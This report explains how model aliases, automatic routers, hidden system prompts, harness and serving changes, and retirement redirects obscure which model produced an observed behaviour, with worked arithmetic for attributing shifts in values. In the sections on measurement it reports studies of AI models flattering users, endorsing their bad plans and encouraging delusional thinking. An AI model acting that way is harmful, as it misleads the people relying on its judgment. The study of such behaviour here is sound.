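# Model aliases, automatic routers and unannounced model swaps as obstacles to attributing AI behavior

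## How a request to an AI model becomes an answer

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. Most people use one through a company's service, either a chat application such as ChatGPT or Claude or an application programming interface (API), which lets a developer's software send requests to the company's servers. Both show a model name, and most people assume it identifies the program that answered. But the name stands for a chain of components, and the company can change nearly all of them without changing the name. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared tests of a single OpenAI model name from August and October 2025 and found that the ratio of harmful to helpful behavior went from about ten to one to roughly the reverse.

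Attribution means establishing which model or setting produced an observed behavior, from what date, and through what change. The behavior of interest here is a model's expressed values, meaning the priorities and judgments it shows in its answers, such as what it refuses, endorses or flatters. The word "expressed" leaves open whether the model has values in some deeper sense. Expressed values can be measured. For example, anyone with enough queries can estimate how often a model approves of a user's bad plan.

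Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. They took 100 posts in which people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute, and paired each post with a rewrite that reverses the moral situation. A model that sides with the poster in both versions is agreeing with whoever is asking. The endorsement rate is the share of pairs in which this happens.

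That rate depends on the conversation as well as on the model, because the same question about a risky investment is a different input at turn fifteen than at turn one. *Values in the Wild* (2025), an analysis of hundreds of thousands of conversations with Claude, found that the values Claude expressed depended heavily on those the human had expressed. In *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) over several turns, 94% of the failures came after the model's first reply.

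### One message through a chat application

Suppose someone opens ChatGPT in December 2026 and types: "I'm putting my savings into my cousin's restaurant. Good plan, right?"

The name a user picks from the menu does not by itself determine which model answers. According to OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, "Latest" runs GPT-6.2 for people whose menu shows GPT-6.2, while in the older menu a selection of "Latest" moves to GPT-6. "Instant" runs GPT-5.6 Luna for free users and GPT-6 Sol for subscribers who have selected GPT-6. The thinking-effort control can also change the model. Under GPT-6, every level up to Extra High runs GPT-6 Sol, and Pro runs GPT-6 Astra.

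Software called a router may then choose which model, or how much reasoning, each request gets. Goldman reported in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (2025) that many users thought GPT-5 was a single model, when it was several models behind a router. Quotas can have a similar effect. OpenAI automatically switches subscribers on its $200 plan to GPT-5.6 Thinking when they use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro. The company can adjust the router or the quota without renaming anything.

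The request eventually reaches a snapshot, a fixed version of a model that is usually named with a date. Chat applications generally don't show which snapshot they use, so a newer one can replace an older one under the same label.

Before the user's message, the application inserts a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user normally never sees. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company periodically updates the system prompt in its Claude applications. For current models, it publishes one version of the core text, which is used in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions. A new sentence asking for bluntness about financial risk could change the reply to the restaurant question, and the user would not see on the screen that the instructions had changed.

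The harness is the application code around the model that manages its prompts, memory, tools and settings. It might insert a saved note that this user lost money on a café, run a web search, or drop the early part of a long conversation. Revising any of these routines can change the answer. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* stresses that a test of an agent always tests the harness and the model together.

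The reasoning setting controls how much reasoning the model does before it answers. The user may choose a level, but the company decides what each level means and which one is the default.

The request then reaches the serving stack, the hardware and software that run the model and select its output. The company can store the model's weights at lower numerical precision to save money (quantization), install new inference code or move to different chips. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) counts all of these, along with retraining and system-prompt edits, among the changes that can shift the output of an endpoint, which is one model name served by one provider at one address.

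The serving stack then samples the answer one token at a time from the probabilities the model computes. The application formats the text, and may filter it, before showing it to the user.

### The same message through an API

A developer who sends the restaurant question through an API sees and controls more of this chain. The model name in the request can be an alias, which the provider can point to a different snapshot, or the name of a specific snapshot (pinning). By default, the request includes no product system prompt, saved memory or tools. The developer writes the instructions, builds the harness and sets the reasoning effort.

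Developers' control is limited. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that GPT-6 Astra does not accept a custom temperature, the setting for how much randomness enters the choice of each token. It also does not return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens. OpenAI can also change what developers receive without changing the model's name. On September 25, 2026, it fixed an image-encoding bug in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, kept both names, and advised developers who send images to rerun their evaluations. A month later it changed the default way its hosted agents condense long conversations, which is a change of harness. Some API names, such as gpt-6.2-sol-healthcare, refer to a model paired with a harness, in this case one built for clinical questions.

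Asking a model what it is does not reliably identify it. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked several open-weight models identity questions 500 times each. At best, the models gave a family name and a developer. Direct questions about size or quantization succeeded less than 5% of the time, and a system prompt with a false identity caused most of the models tested with it to misidentify themselves.

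### How far the two paths diverge

Researchers mostly test models through APIs, because automating a chat application is slow and awkward. Readers then apply the results to the chat application, but the evidence suggests they shouldn't, at least for the values a model expresses.

Between March and May 2026, Wang and colleagues sent identical prompts, seconds apart, through the API and the chat applications for seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Across nine benchmarks, the systems scored an average of 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. The gap was much wider on the paired disputes, where models sided with the poster both times in about 21% of pairs through the API and 33% through the chat applications. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 27% and 56%. GPT 5.3 Instant did so slightly less often through the chat application, but the difference could be due to chance.

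They also tried to make the API reproduce the application. Adding approximate copies of the hidden system prompts cut the average absolute gap only from 6.5 points to 6.4. Varying the temperature and other sampling settings had no significant effect on accuracy, and varying the reasoning budget mattered in one case. But those last experiments used a social-bias test and a sentence-completion test, so they don't show how much of Haiku's gap on the disputes comes from reasoning settings. The researchers also could not confirm that the application and the API were running the same snapshot, so some of the gap may come from a difference between models.

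Kirgis and colleagues' results suggest that no standard correction can account for the differences between a model's behavior through the API and in the chat application. They ran 20-turn conversations in which a simulated user drifted into delusion or conspiracy thinking. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior through the API as in the application, and the application referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. For GPT-5 the gap was smaller and ran in the opposite direction, so no fixed adjustment fits both models, even though they come from the same company. The exact ratios deserve little weight, because there were only 14 conversations per condition and the graders agreed only moderately. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave psychometric questionnaires to seven models both ways and found lower hostility scores through the API.

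### A formula for the chain

All of this fits in one line:

P_t(y | x, u) = Σ_m r_t(m | x, u) × p_m(y | x, c_t)

The left side is the probability that the service returns the answer y at time t, given that user u sends the prompt x. The vertical bar means "given". The prompt here means everything that arrives from the user's side, including earlier turns and saved memories.

On the right, m is a model that might answer. The term r_t(m | x, u) is the chance that the service gives this request to model m at time t. It can depend on the prompt, since a router may send hard questions to a stronger model, and on the user, whose plan, quota or experimental group may matter. The term p_m(y | x, c_t) is the chance that model m, once chosen, produces the answer y. Here c_t covers the conditions at time t: the system prompt, the harness and the serving settings, including reasoning effort and temperature.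 The sum Σ_m adds up the product of the two chances over all the models.

The formula comes from work on catching dishonest providers. Cai and colleagues described a mixture of two models, the advertised one and a cheaper substitute. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, let the probability of using each model depend on the prompt and on past interactions. The formula doesn't assume bad intent, so it applies equally well to an openly announced router.

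To see what the formula does, take a service with two models. Model A endorses 20% of bad plans and model B endorses 50%. The service sends 90% of requests to A and 10% to B, so users see a rate of 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 50% = 23%. A month later they see 32%. Here are three ways to get there:

- A change in r: the company sends 40% of requests to B, which gives 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 50% = 32%. Neither model has changed. This is a composition effect, a shift in an average that comes only from a new mix of models.
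- A change in p: the company retrains A and keeps its label, and A now endorses 30% of bad plans. The sum is 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 50% = 32%.
- A change in c: a warmer system prompt adds nine points to each model's rate. The sum is 0.9 × 29% + 0.1 × 59% = 32%.

The average is the same in each case, so the average cannot reveal which one happened. (Strictly, a snapshot never changes, so retraining A creates a new m and moves A's share of r to it. It is simpler to call any change of weights behind a label a change in p.)

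*FIGS* tested the effect of a system prompt by running eight models with and without a "factual" one. With the prompt, every model's sycophancy rate fell by more than the statistical uncertainty, but seven of the eight also became significantly worse at giving sympathy where the user deserved it. Someone who saw only the answers might well have concluded that the company had trained a colder model.

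### Why two different answers do not show two different models

For each possible next token i, a model computes a score z_i. The serving stack converts the scores into probabilities at temperature T:

P(i, T) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The denominator adds up the same quantity over every token j in the vocabulary, so that the probabilities sum to one. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top-scoring token, and a high one spreads it out. The stack then draws a token at random, appends it to the text and repeats. Each draw affects the ones that follow, so a reply that starts with "Congratulations" may reach the opposite conclusion from one that starts with "Honestly".

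If one unchanged model endorses the restaurant plan 25% of the time, two people who ask about it will get opposite verdicts with probability 2 × 0.25 × 0.75, or 37.5%. The chance that the model declines to endorse the plan three times in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%. Anthropic uses the same calculation to argue for running repeated trials and reporting proportions. Screenshots showing a warning yesterday and encouragement today are therefore very weak evidence that anything changed.

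Refusals vary in the same way. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) repeated prompts with five different random seeds (the numbers that start the random draws). At a temperature of 1.0, the decision to refuse or comply changed on 12–24% of prompts, depending on the model. At temperature zero, where the stack should always pick the most likely token, it still changed on 5–12%, partly because of hardware noise and partly because the grading was inconsistent.

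Measured rates also vary between runs. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), seven models faced a simulated insider-trading dilemma 300 times at each temperature, and repeated runs at one temperature differed by 3–10 percentage points. Much of that is ordinary counting error. If the true rate is 50%, six runs of 300 will typically span about seven points. The spread did not shrink at low temperatures, so token sampling cannot be the only source. Changing the temperature, which is a change in c, moved one model's rate by up to 48 points, and such a shift can easily be mistaken for a change of model.

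How much one can conclude from the service's rise from 23% to 32% depends on how many answers were tested. With 100 independent answers before and 100 after, the standard error of the difference is about six points, so a nine-point rise could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 answers each time, the standard error falls to about two points, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

### Three questions of attribution

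Once a difference is too large for chance, there are three things to find out, and they call for different evidence.

Determining when the behavior changed means finding the date at which P_t in the formula changed. This requires repeated measurements with the same prompts along the same path, but no theory of why the change happened.

Reproducing the earlier behavior requires the old r, p and c together. Pinning a snapshot can keep the model's weights fixed, but it doesn't restore an earlier router or an unpublished system prompt, so even an accurate observation may be impossible to repeat.

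To explain a change, one has to learn whether r, p or c changed, and preferably what the company did to change it. This is usually the hardest of the three questions to answer from outside. Wang and colleagues point out that researchers who cannot intervene on individual layers cannot tell whether the cause was a new snapshot, revised instructions, a change elsewhere in the system, or some interaction of these.

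Answering one question may leave the others open. Hourly tests can date a change precisely without revealing its cause. If a company announces that it rewrote a system prompt but never releases the old text, researchers know the cause but still can't reproduce the earlier behavior.

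## Finding the version behind a model name

A developer can often find out which snapshot answered an API request, because providers publish their naming rules, their changes and their retirement dates. Chat applications offer much less, so what follows applies to API names. The lookup takes a few minutes:

1. Find the name on the provider's model page and check whether it is an alias or a snapshot.
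2. Send a short request under that name.
3. Compare the name in the request with the name in the response.
4. Search the changelog for both names, and write down each date on which the provider moved a name or altered the service behind it.
5. Look up both names in the retirement list, which gives the date when access ends.

If the response names a more specific model than the request, the requested name was an alias for that model. If the response names a different model, the provider redirected the request or a fallback occurred. If the two names match, the name could be a fixed snapshot or an alias that the server copied back unchanged. For example, in OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its main API calls, the sample request and response both name gpt-6.2-astra. The returned name is also only a label that the provider attaches, and checking it against the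 model's behavior takes repeated measurement.

### Telling an alias from a snapshot

For many OpenAI models, a name with a date refers to a fixed version, while a name without one can be switched to a different version. For example, gpt-5-2025-08-07 is a snapshot and gpt-5 is its alias. But some dated names can also be switched, and some undated names are fixed.

According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, models before the Claude 4.6 generation have dated names, such as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, and a shorter alias, such as claude-sonnet-4-5, which refers to the newest dated snapshot of that version. From 4.6 onward, names such as claude-sonnet-4-6 and the current claude-fable-5-2 have no date, and each refers to a single snapshot for as long as the name exists. An undated name can therefore come to refer to a different snapshot only if it belongs to a model from before 4.6. In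 2025, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*, the company typically repointed these older aliases within a week of releasing a new snapshot.

Google has redirected even a model name that contained a date. Google's changelog (2026) shows that it released gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 on April 4, 2025, pointed that name at a newer preview on May 6, and redirected it to the stable gemini-2.5-pro on June 26. Anyone who kept sending requests to the "03-25" name from its release until after the June change was testing three different models.

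Since September 2025, Google has divided model names into stable, preview, latest and experimental. Names containing "latest" switch to the new model at every release, after two weeks' notice by email. Stable names, such as gemini-3.5-flash, "usually don't change", which is a weaker promise than Anthropic's. The convention doesn't cover older names. For example, gemini-1.5-flash, which looks like a stable name, was an alias that Google switched to gemini-1.5-flash-002 in November 2024.

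Naming practices vary as much among companies that release open-weight (downloadable) models as among other companies. Mistral AI's *Model lifecycle policy* describes names with three levels of specificity. mistral-medium-latest points to the newest generally available version of any generation, mistral-medium-3 to the newest version within generation 3, and mistral-medium-3-5 to one fixed version. The company warns that names whose target can change may expose developers to "silent updates" in behavior and price.

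DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, gives API users less information about which version they are using. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* has separate rows for the name a developer types and the version behind it, but in July 2026 the version row for deepseek-v4-flash read only "DeepSeek-V4-Flash". At the end of that month the company put a retrained model behind the name, and a label that general could not have shown which of the two models was in use.

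| Company | Names that can move | Names for a fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-5, gpt-5.6, chat-latest | gpt-5-2025-08-07 |
| Anthropic | claude-sonnet-4-5 | claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, claude-sonnet-4-6 |
| Google | gemini-flash-latest | gemini-3.5-flash ("usually") |
| Mistral AI | mistral-medium-latest, mistral-medium-3 | mistral-medium-3-5 |
| DeepSeek | deepseek-flash, deepseek-v4-pro | none in its changelog |

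### When an alias moves

In the best-documented alias changes, both versions remain available. On December 15, 2025, OpenAI released a new snapshot of gpt-realtime-mini, a small voice model. The alias stayed on the October version until January 13, 2026, when OpenAI moved it to the December snapshot and told developers that they could still request the October version as gpt-realtime-mini-2025-10-06.

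Someone who noticed in mid-January that the voice model had become more flattering could therefore run the two dated versions side by side. If the December version flattered more, the alias's switch to it would explain the change, but if the two behaved alike, the cause lay elsewhere. The changelog matters for dating the change because the new snapshot's name and release date both point to mid-December, but users of the alias didn't get it until a month later.

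An alias can also hide which of several sibling models was used. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 as three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, and the alias gpt-5.6 points to gpt-5.6-sol, the most capable. A researcher who reports API results for "GPT-5.6" has probably tested Sol, while a free ChatGPT user who picks Instant gets GPT-5.6 Luna. The researcher and the user could describe the model's behavior differently and both be right, because they used different models, even if neither model had changed over time.

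OpenAI's "chat-latest" names are harder to work with. They give developers the model that ChatGPT currently uses, which is what someone studying ordinary users' experience would want. OpenAI announced new snapshots behind chat-latest on May 5, May 28, June 24 and August 6, 2026, without giving a dated name for any of them. In May and June, it described the alias as pointing to the latest Instant model in ChatGPT, but in August it described it as pointing to the latest model for Plus and Pro subscribers. A shift in behavior on August 6 might therefore reflect a newer version of the same model or a switch to a different one. The changelog gives the date of each change, but nobody outside the company can go back and test the earlier version.

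Developers had complained about this earlier. In *Feature Request*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a researcher asked for dated versions of gpt-5-chat-latest so that published results would stay comparable. The researcher did not mind if the built-in system prompt stayed secret, as long as the model's behavior did not change. Another developer had found that this model suited their application best, but thought it risky to build on a name they could not pin to one version. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives July 23, 2026 as the name's shutdown date and lists no dated version of it.

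DeepSeek changed the models behind its older API names even more often. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) lists eleven changes to the model behind deepseek-chat between May 2024 and April 2026. Two of those changes came a week apart, on September 22 and 29, 2025, so a study that collected answers for three weeks around those dates could have mixed three models under one name.

A small engineering change can still affect a model's values. The July 31, 2026, update to deepseek-v4-flash kept the architecture and size of the earlier preview and redid only the post-training, the later stage of training in which developers shape how a model responds to people. DeepSeek reported the new version's results on coding and agent benchmarks, which don't measure whether it refuses or flatters more. It also said the models in its own app and website had not changed that day, so the update would not explain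 any difference app users saw on July 31.

### Retirement redirects

When a provider retires a model, requests for the old name can fail or go to a different model. Failure is better for attribution because researchers notice when an experiment stops, whereas a redirected experiment keeps running on a model they didn't choose. According to Google's *model versions*, a request for a retired model on Google Cloud typically returns an error. Nebius' *Model Deprecations* (2026) states that Nebius, which hosts open-weight models, does not reroute such requests.

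The practice can differ between two services of the same company. On February 26, 2026, Google announced that gemini-3-pro-preview would shut down in its Gemini API on March 9. On that day, Google shut the model down and redirected its name to gemini-3.1-pro-preview, although a developer who read only the notice would have expected an error. An alias can also point to a name that is later redirected. Google had pointed gemini-pro-latest at gemini-3-pro-preview in January, so unless it moved that alias before the March redirect, the redirect changed the model behind both names. Tech Dev Notes (2026), which reposts Google's changelog, reports that Google switched the corresponding Flash alias, gemini-flash-latest, directly to gemini-3.5-flash on May 19.

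DeepSeek announced a redirect that never happened. On September 10, 2026, DeepSeek (2026) launched V4.1 Flash and said that from 04:00 UTC on September 14 it would send all requests for deepseek-v4-pro to the new model, at the new model's price, until a V4.1 Pro was ready. The company now states in its changelog that V4 Pro will remain available after September 14 with billing unchanged, and Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026) confirms that the reversal came before the redirect took effect.

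Someone who found only the launch notice would conclude that the model changed on September 14, and might well see a shift in V4 Pro's answers around that date, because small samples always vary somewhat. The changelog alone would not make the sequence clear either, because it records the reversal under the September 10 entry without saying when it happened. A researcher who finds an announcement of a future change needs to check what happened on the day, ideally by comparing a request sent before the change was due with one sent after.

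DeepSeek carried out the rest of the plan, retiring V4 Flash and routing deepseek-v4-flash to V4.1 Flash, which has a new architecture. On October 17 it updated V4.1 Flash too. If the redirect was still in place then, the name deepseek-v4-flash had pointed to four models in under six months: the April preview, the retrained July version, V4.1 Flash and its October update.

Together AI's *Deprecations* has the most explicit policy on redirects. The company, which hosts other developers' open-weight models, redirects requests to a new release after three days' notice if it judges the release to be an upgrade within the same lineage, with strongly compatible behavior. It treats a release with a different architecture or noticeably different outputs as a new model, and developers have to switch to it themselves. The distinction is reasonable, but it won't protect someone who studies models' values,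 because the upgrades it lists include "safety tuning", and a model can format its answers and call tools exactly as before while refusing quite different requests.

The company has also applied the policy loosely. It redirects Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512 and describes the newer model as the same lineage. Judging by their names, the newer model has twice as many parameters and belongs to a different series. The researcher in this case wasn't careless, because "v0.3" is a specific version, not an alias.

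Even a published redirect table can be out of date. Together AI lists DeepSeek-V3 as redirecting to DeepSeek-V3.1, but the same page lists DeepSeek-V3.1 as removed from its shared servers on May 14, 2026. Only a test request would show what the old name does now. Customers can keep running the original version of a redirected model by renting a dedicated endpoint, a server reserved for them.

### What pinning secures

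Pinning a model version fixes its weights, which rules out retraining as the cause of a later change. In the formula for the chain, pinning also sets r to 1 for a single model, barring a fallback. The conditions c_t can still vary with time.

Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration of an existing model name, but says that the request router, the safety classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers) and the sampling logic can change. "Configuration" must therefore mean something narrower than every setting that affects the output. The company adds that if a previously stable name starts to behave differently, an infrastructure update is the most likely cause. Anthropic has the best view of its own systems, but this is general guidance, and a researcher should still rule out chance and changes in their own harness before accepting it for a particular case.

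According to its changelog, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 run about 40% faster for API customers on February 3, 2026, by reworking its serving stack without changing the weights. Developers who had pinned the model would have received the change anyway. OpenAI did not report whether the faster version gave different answers, and the changelog lists no way to request the slower one.

### The seed and system_fingerprint fields

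OpenAI once offered a partial remedy through two API fields, introduced in November 2023 and described in its *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023). Developers who sent the same seed with the same request got mostly the same output each time. The response also included a system_fingerprint, which OpenAI (2023) defined as an identifier for the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other configuration.

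Together they would have been very useful for attribution. A new fingerprint would have shown that something changed on OpenAI's side between two requests, though not whether it was the weights or the infrastructure. An unchanged fingerprint would have been evidence that neither had changed.

The seed was always the weaker of the two because it fixes the random numbers used in sampling but not the model's probabilities. OpenAI promised only its best effort to make seeded outputs repeatable. To draw a token, a serving stack can lay the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and pick the token where a random number lands. Suppose the reply to the restaurant question starts with "Congratulations" if the number falls below 0.250, and the seed produces 0.2495. If hardware noise lowers the probability of that word to 0.249, the stack picks a different opening, and the rest of the reply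 can change too.

Developers reported problems with both fields. In the forum thread *Lack of determinisim even with temp 0 and fixed seed*, one developer described inconsistent answers and an empty fingerprint. In another, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a developer could find no seed setting in the Responses API, the newer interface that OpenAI recommends for new projects. These are individual complaints, but by late November 2026 OpenAI had marked both fields as deprecated in its documentation, and its sample response for GPT-6.2 Astra contained no fingerprint. The company suggests a replacement for every other deprecated field on that page, but none for these two.

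### How reproduction expires

Researchers can repeat a test on a snapshot only while the provider still runs it. OpenAI will shut down the first GPT-5 snapshot, gpt-5-2025-08-07, on December 11, 2026, together with the original GPT-5 mini and nano. It gave six months' notice, its standard minimum for generally available models. Specialized variants get at least three months, and previews may get as little as two weeks. Developers can check shutdown dates automatically through an optional field in OpenAI's list of models.

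The alias gpt-5 shuts down on the same day. OpenAI defines a shutdown as the point when a model stops accepting requests through the standard API, so old code should fail instead of quietly getting answers from GPT-6. OpenAI listed gpt-5.6-sol as the recommended replacement in August, but by November it listed gpt-6.1-sol. Teams that followed this advice at different times could have ended up on different models.

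After December 11, researchers can still analyze the GPT-5 answers they saved, but they can't ask the model anything new through the standard API. The cost of that is easy to underestimate. Take the service from the earlier example, whose endorsement rate for bad plans rose from 23% to 32%, and suppose a researcher collected only 100 answers before the old version disappeared. The standard error of the difference is

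√(0.23 × 0.77 / 100 + 0.32 × 0.68 / n)

where n is the number of answers from the new version. With n = 100 it is about 6.3 percentage points. With n = 1,000 it is 4.5. However large n gets, it never falls below 4.2, because the first term is stuck. A nine-point rise will always be only about two standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive, and no amount of later work can improve on it. A thousand answers collected before the shutdown would have brought the floor down to 1.3 points.

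Developers may have only a short time to compare two versions directly. After the gpt-realtime-mini alias moved from the October version to the December version, they had just over six months to run both before OpenAI shut down the October version on July 23, 2026. The December version is scheduled to shut down on January 20, 2027. In the forum thread about gpt-5-chat-latest, one developer suggested GPT-4.1 as an alternative because it had a dated snapshot. That snapshot is scheduled to shut down on January 14, 2027, as are two dated versions of GPT-4o. OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date, and others have proposed longer access for research.

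Open weights avoid the problem for anyone with the hardware to run them. According to *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, vLLM's guide to running the model with its open-source program, the September and October versions are separate downloads that share the same architecture, settings, tokenizer and prompt format and differ only in their weights. A researcher can run both on the same machine, send them the same prompts and attribute any difference beyond chance to the weights. DeepSeek's API does not allow this comparison because the name deepseek-flash leads only to the newer version. The test cannot detect changes DeepSeek may have made to its own servers between September and October.

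## Finding which model answered when a router chooses

When a model name leads to a router, two people who send the same message a second apart can get answers from different models, and they can't use a list of snapshots to find out which model answered. The best-known case is the router that OpenAI added to ChatGPT with GPT-5 on August 7, 2025.

### The GPT-5 router

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, a fast model called gpt-5-main answered most questions and a reasoning model called gpt-5-thinking answered the harder ones. A router chose between them based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit intent, such as a user writing "think hard about this". Once users reached their usage limits, a mini version of each model handled their remaining queries, whatever they asked. The name GPT-5 therefore covered at least four models.

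OpenAI did not publish the decision rule, and *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* lists the router's architecture among the undisclosed details. A generic router that weighs difficulty against cost works roughly like this:

send x to model B if q_B(x) − q_A(x) > λ × (k_B − k_A)

Here q is the router's estimate of how good each model's answer to x would be, k is the money or waiting time the answer requires, and λ is the weight the company gives to k. Raising λ moves borderline requests to the cheaper model A, so some users get different answers although nobody has retrained or renamed a model.

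OpenAI also trained the router continuously on when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and the measured correctness of responses. The term r in the formula for the chain could therefore drift from week to week without a changelog entry. This makes it harder to study values, because if users prefer the model that praises their restaurant plan, a router that learns from preferences might send more such questions to that model. OpenAI has not reported this happening, but outsiders had no way to check.

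Developers could bypass the router, because the API gave direct access to gpt-5-thinking and its smaller versions. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* also introduced a "minimal" setting for reasoning effort, but a reasoning model that reasons very little is still a different model from gpt-5-main. A researcher who tested gpt-5 through the API was therefore studying a model that did not answer most ChatGPT questions.

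### From launch fault to rollback

The router failed on its first day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X on August 8 that the "autoswitcher" had been out of service for part of the previous day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". He added that the company was adjusting when the router switched models and would make clearer which model was answering. Someone who compared GPT-5's answers from August 7 and August 9 could have found a large difference even if none of the models had changed.

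Paid users could select GPT-5 Thinking from the start, but Willison (2025) recorded that they lost their older models as soon as their accounts received GPT-5. Their old GPT-4o chats then reopened in GPT-5, and their o3 chats in GPT-5-Thinking, he noted. After complaints, GPT-4o was back in the menu for all paid users by August 12. Zeff (2025) reported in *ChatGPT’s model picker is back, and it’s complicated* that on the same day OpenAI gave all users a choice of Auto, Fast and Thinking. Auto kept the router, and the other two let users choose for themselves.

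On December 11, 2025, OpenAI stopped routing harder questions to the reasoning model for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan. In its *ChatGPT release notes*, OpenAI said it did this "to maximize choice". *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), a short news summary, gives a different reason, which could also be true: the router had reduced the number of daily users, who preferred fast answers to better ones.

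OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the same day, which makes changes in behavior harder to attribute. A free user who found ChatGPT blunter on December 12 might have been noticing the new model, the loss of occasional answers from the reasoning model, or both. Plus and Pro subscribers also got the new model but kept the router, so a shift that appeared only in free accounts would be some evidence that removing the router caused it.

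The router remained available to subscribers until September 14, 2026, though it became harder to see. In March 2026, OpenAI moved the Auto function into a "Configure" menu, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI overhauls ChatGPT's model selection*. From then until September, two Plus subscribers could both select Instant but be on different systems if only one had automatic switching on. A report from that period that mentions only the plan and the menu choice doesn't establish which model answered.

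### What Altman's percentages count

On August 10, 2025, three days after the launch, Altman posted that the share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. These figures include people who picked the reasoning model themselves, and they don't measure the share of requests that went to reasoning models. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* attributes the free-user rise to four months of routing, but Altman posted the same numbers in the router's first week.

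The difference between users and requests matters because r is a share of requests. This example uses invented refusal rates and treats the Plus figures as if they were shares of requests. The fast model refuses 10% of a set of test prompts and the reasoning model 30%.

- Before: 0.93 × 10% + 0.07 × 30% = 11.4%
- After: 0.76 × 10% + 0.24 × 30% = 14.8%

In this example, ChatGPT now refuses almost a third more often even though neither model has changed. This is a composition effect, meaning that the overall rate rose because the mix of models answering changed. With 1,000 answers from each period, the rise would be a little over two standard errors. A careful researcher might well report that GPT-5 had become more cautious, which would be true of the service but not of the models.

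When the models stay the same and the router's choice is unrelated to the prompt, a routing change moves the average by the change in share times the gap between the models, here 0.17 × 20 = 3.4 points. If the two models behave alike, the average changes little, however many requests the router shifts.

Suppose instead that every Plus subscriber sends ten messages a day, and that those who use the reasoning model use it for one of them. The same 7% and 24% of users then correspond to 0.7% and 2.4% of requests, and the average rises from 10.14% to 10.48%, which almost no test would detect. If reasoning users are also the heaviest users, the shift could be larger than in the first version. Altman's figures make it very likely that more answers came from reasoning models, but they don't show how many more.

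### Routers do not choose at random

The arithmetic above treats the router as picking models at random with fixed probabilities. A real router's choice depends on the prompt, which creates a second, less obvious source of error.

Suppose two models behave identically, each refusing 5% of plain prompts and 25% of difficult ones (the numbers are again invented). A researcher sends 100 prompts of each kind, and the router passes 10 of the plain ones and 50 of the difficult ones to the reasoning model and the rest to the fast model. On average, the reasoning model refuses 13 of its 60 prompts, or 22%, while the fast model refuses 17 of its 140, or 12%. The reasoning model looks nearly twice as cautious only because a larger share of its prompts were difficult.

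Sorting answers by the model that produced them is therefore not enough. The researcher has to send both models the same prompts.

### How ChatGPT chooses in late 2026

By late 2026, most ChatGPT users choose how much reasoning they get. OpenAI says that on Plus and Pro, asking ChatGPT to "think harder" no longer triggers a switch, though ChatGPT can still switch for safety reasons. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* and *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits* give the rules for business customers.

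| Plan | Does Instant add reasoning for harder questions? | How the user controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Free, Go | No, since December 2025 | Select Think |
| Plus, Pro | No, since September 2026 | Move the Thinking slider |
| Business | Yes | Adjust "Higher intelligence" in the settings |
| Enterprise, Edu | No, except in workspaces set up for medical routing | Select a level that the workspace allows |

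Where automatic reasoning remains, it usually no longer changes the model. If a Business user selects GPT-6 and their question gets extra reasoning, GPT-6 Sol still answers it. In the formula, this changes c, whereas the GPT-5 router changed r. The extra reasoning can still alter the answer.

Users can also reach an unexpected model in other ways. Older models in Enterprise and Edu workspaces may still route requests for safety or for personal finance features, and the question about putting savings into a cousin's restaurant could plausibly count as personal finance. ChatGPT Voice can pass harder questions to GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. When users reach a Thinking limit, ChatGPT "may continue with another available model", which OpenAI does not name. In March 2026 OpenAI did name the replacement, GPT-5.4 mini, which took over when paid users reached their limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking. But according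 to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, GPT-5.4 mini did not appear in the menu, so those users could not select it for a direct comparison.

OpenAI's pages list different default models for free users. The release notes for October 7, 2026 list GPT-6 Luna for Free and Go users from October 8. OpenAI's help page on choosing models listed GPT-5.6 Luna in October and still did in late November. One page may be out of date, or OpenAI may have changed its plan. A researcher who tested free accounts that autumn should record the model as uncertain.

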